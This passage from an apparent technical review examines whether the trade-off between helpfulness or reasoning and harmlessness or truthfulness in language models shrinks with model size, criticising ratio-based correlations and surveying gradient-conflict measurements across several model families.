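The correlation between the last two columns is +0.99. Both columns fall because width quadruples while neither score doubles. The models themselves are unchanged, but the widest one now looks worst at both tasks even though it reasons best.

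Logarithms show the general rule. If $x$ and $y$ are the scores and $w$ is the width, then

$$\text{Cov}\left(\log\frac{x}{w}, \log\frac{y}{w}\right) = \text{Cov}(\log x, \log y) - \text{Cov}(\log x, \log w) - \text{Cov}(\log y, \log w) + \text{Var}(\log w)$$

The last term is always positive. When width varies much more than the scores do, this term outweighs the others and pushes the correlation towards +1. A better test would keep the scores as they are and compare models with similar parameter counts but different widths.

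Amin acknowledges that a shared denominator can create a false correlation and offers separate evidence from inside the models, the cosine between average activations on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, this cosine fell from 0.725 before the output layer to 0.639 after it, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. But similar activations don't show that a model can score well on both tests. In the 410-million-parameter model, which Amin places in the tax range, the output layer raised the cosine, so an output-layer bottleneck can't explain that model's tax.

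The undivided scores are more useful. The size at which reasoning and truthfulness began to improve together ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, which Amin says were trained on curated data, showed no tax at any size tested. Those families differ in other ways too, but the comparison again suggests that size alone doesn't determine the trade-off.

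### The missing gradient measurement

No study appears to have reported gradient cosines for helpfulness and harmlessness at several sizes of one model family. The closest measurements involve other tasks.

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) used DPO on Janus-Pro, a family of models that both interpret and generate images. The gradients of the two tasks had a negative cosine in 79.8% of batches at 1 billion parameters, but in only 47.5% at 7 billion, close to the 50% expected of unrelated gradients. This is the clearest sign that gradient conflict can fade with size. But the measured conflict was weak even in the smaller model, where the average cosine was −0.003. One gradient was about 11 times as long as the other, and at that angle it would have to be more than 330 times as long for a joint step to harm the task with the shorter gradient. Noise may have hidden a stronger conflict,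 since training the smaller model on understanding alone did make its image generation worse.

Wang and colleagues found more gradient interference in a smaller translation model than in a larger one, and attributed this to competition for capacity. But the smaller model was trained on 8 language pairs and the larger one on 25, so size was not the only difference. Using smaller batches also lowered the cosine similarity between gradients, with no change in model size.

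Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues added new tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models and compared the gradients of one such task with those of ordinary language modelling. The cosine was about 0.10 at 20 million parameters and close to zero at 1 billion. The tasks became more independent, but this doesn't show that conflict shrinks, because gradients with a positive cosine don't conflict. Their theory also predicts that a common task's gradient is shorter in a larger network, because the network has already learned most of that task. A shorter gradient interferes less with a rare task even if the angle between the two tasks' gradients stays the same, so measuring only cosines would miss this effect.

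Because noise shrinks measured cosines, it could also create a false trend with model size. Suppose the true cosine is −0.5 in both a small and a large model. If the true gradient makes up 2% of each measured gradient's squared length in the small model and 0.5% in the large one, the measured cosines will be −0.01 and −0.0025. The conflict would seem a quarter as strong in the large model, even though it is the same in both. Measuring the same-objective baseline at every size would correct for this.

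Even accurate gradient cosines might not predict how the finished models behave. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* compared 63 training runs of models that both interpret and generate images. The runs differed in update rule, data ratio and random seed. No measure of gradient direction taken a quarter of the way through training had a rank correlation that was both at least 0.3 in magnitude and clearly distinguishable from zero. A study of model size would therefore also need to finish training each model and test it on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.
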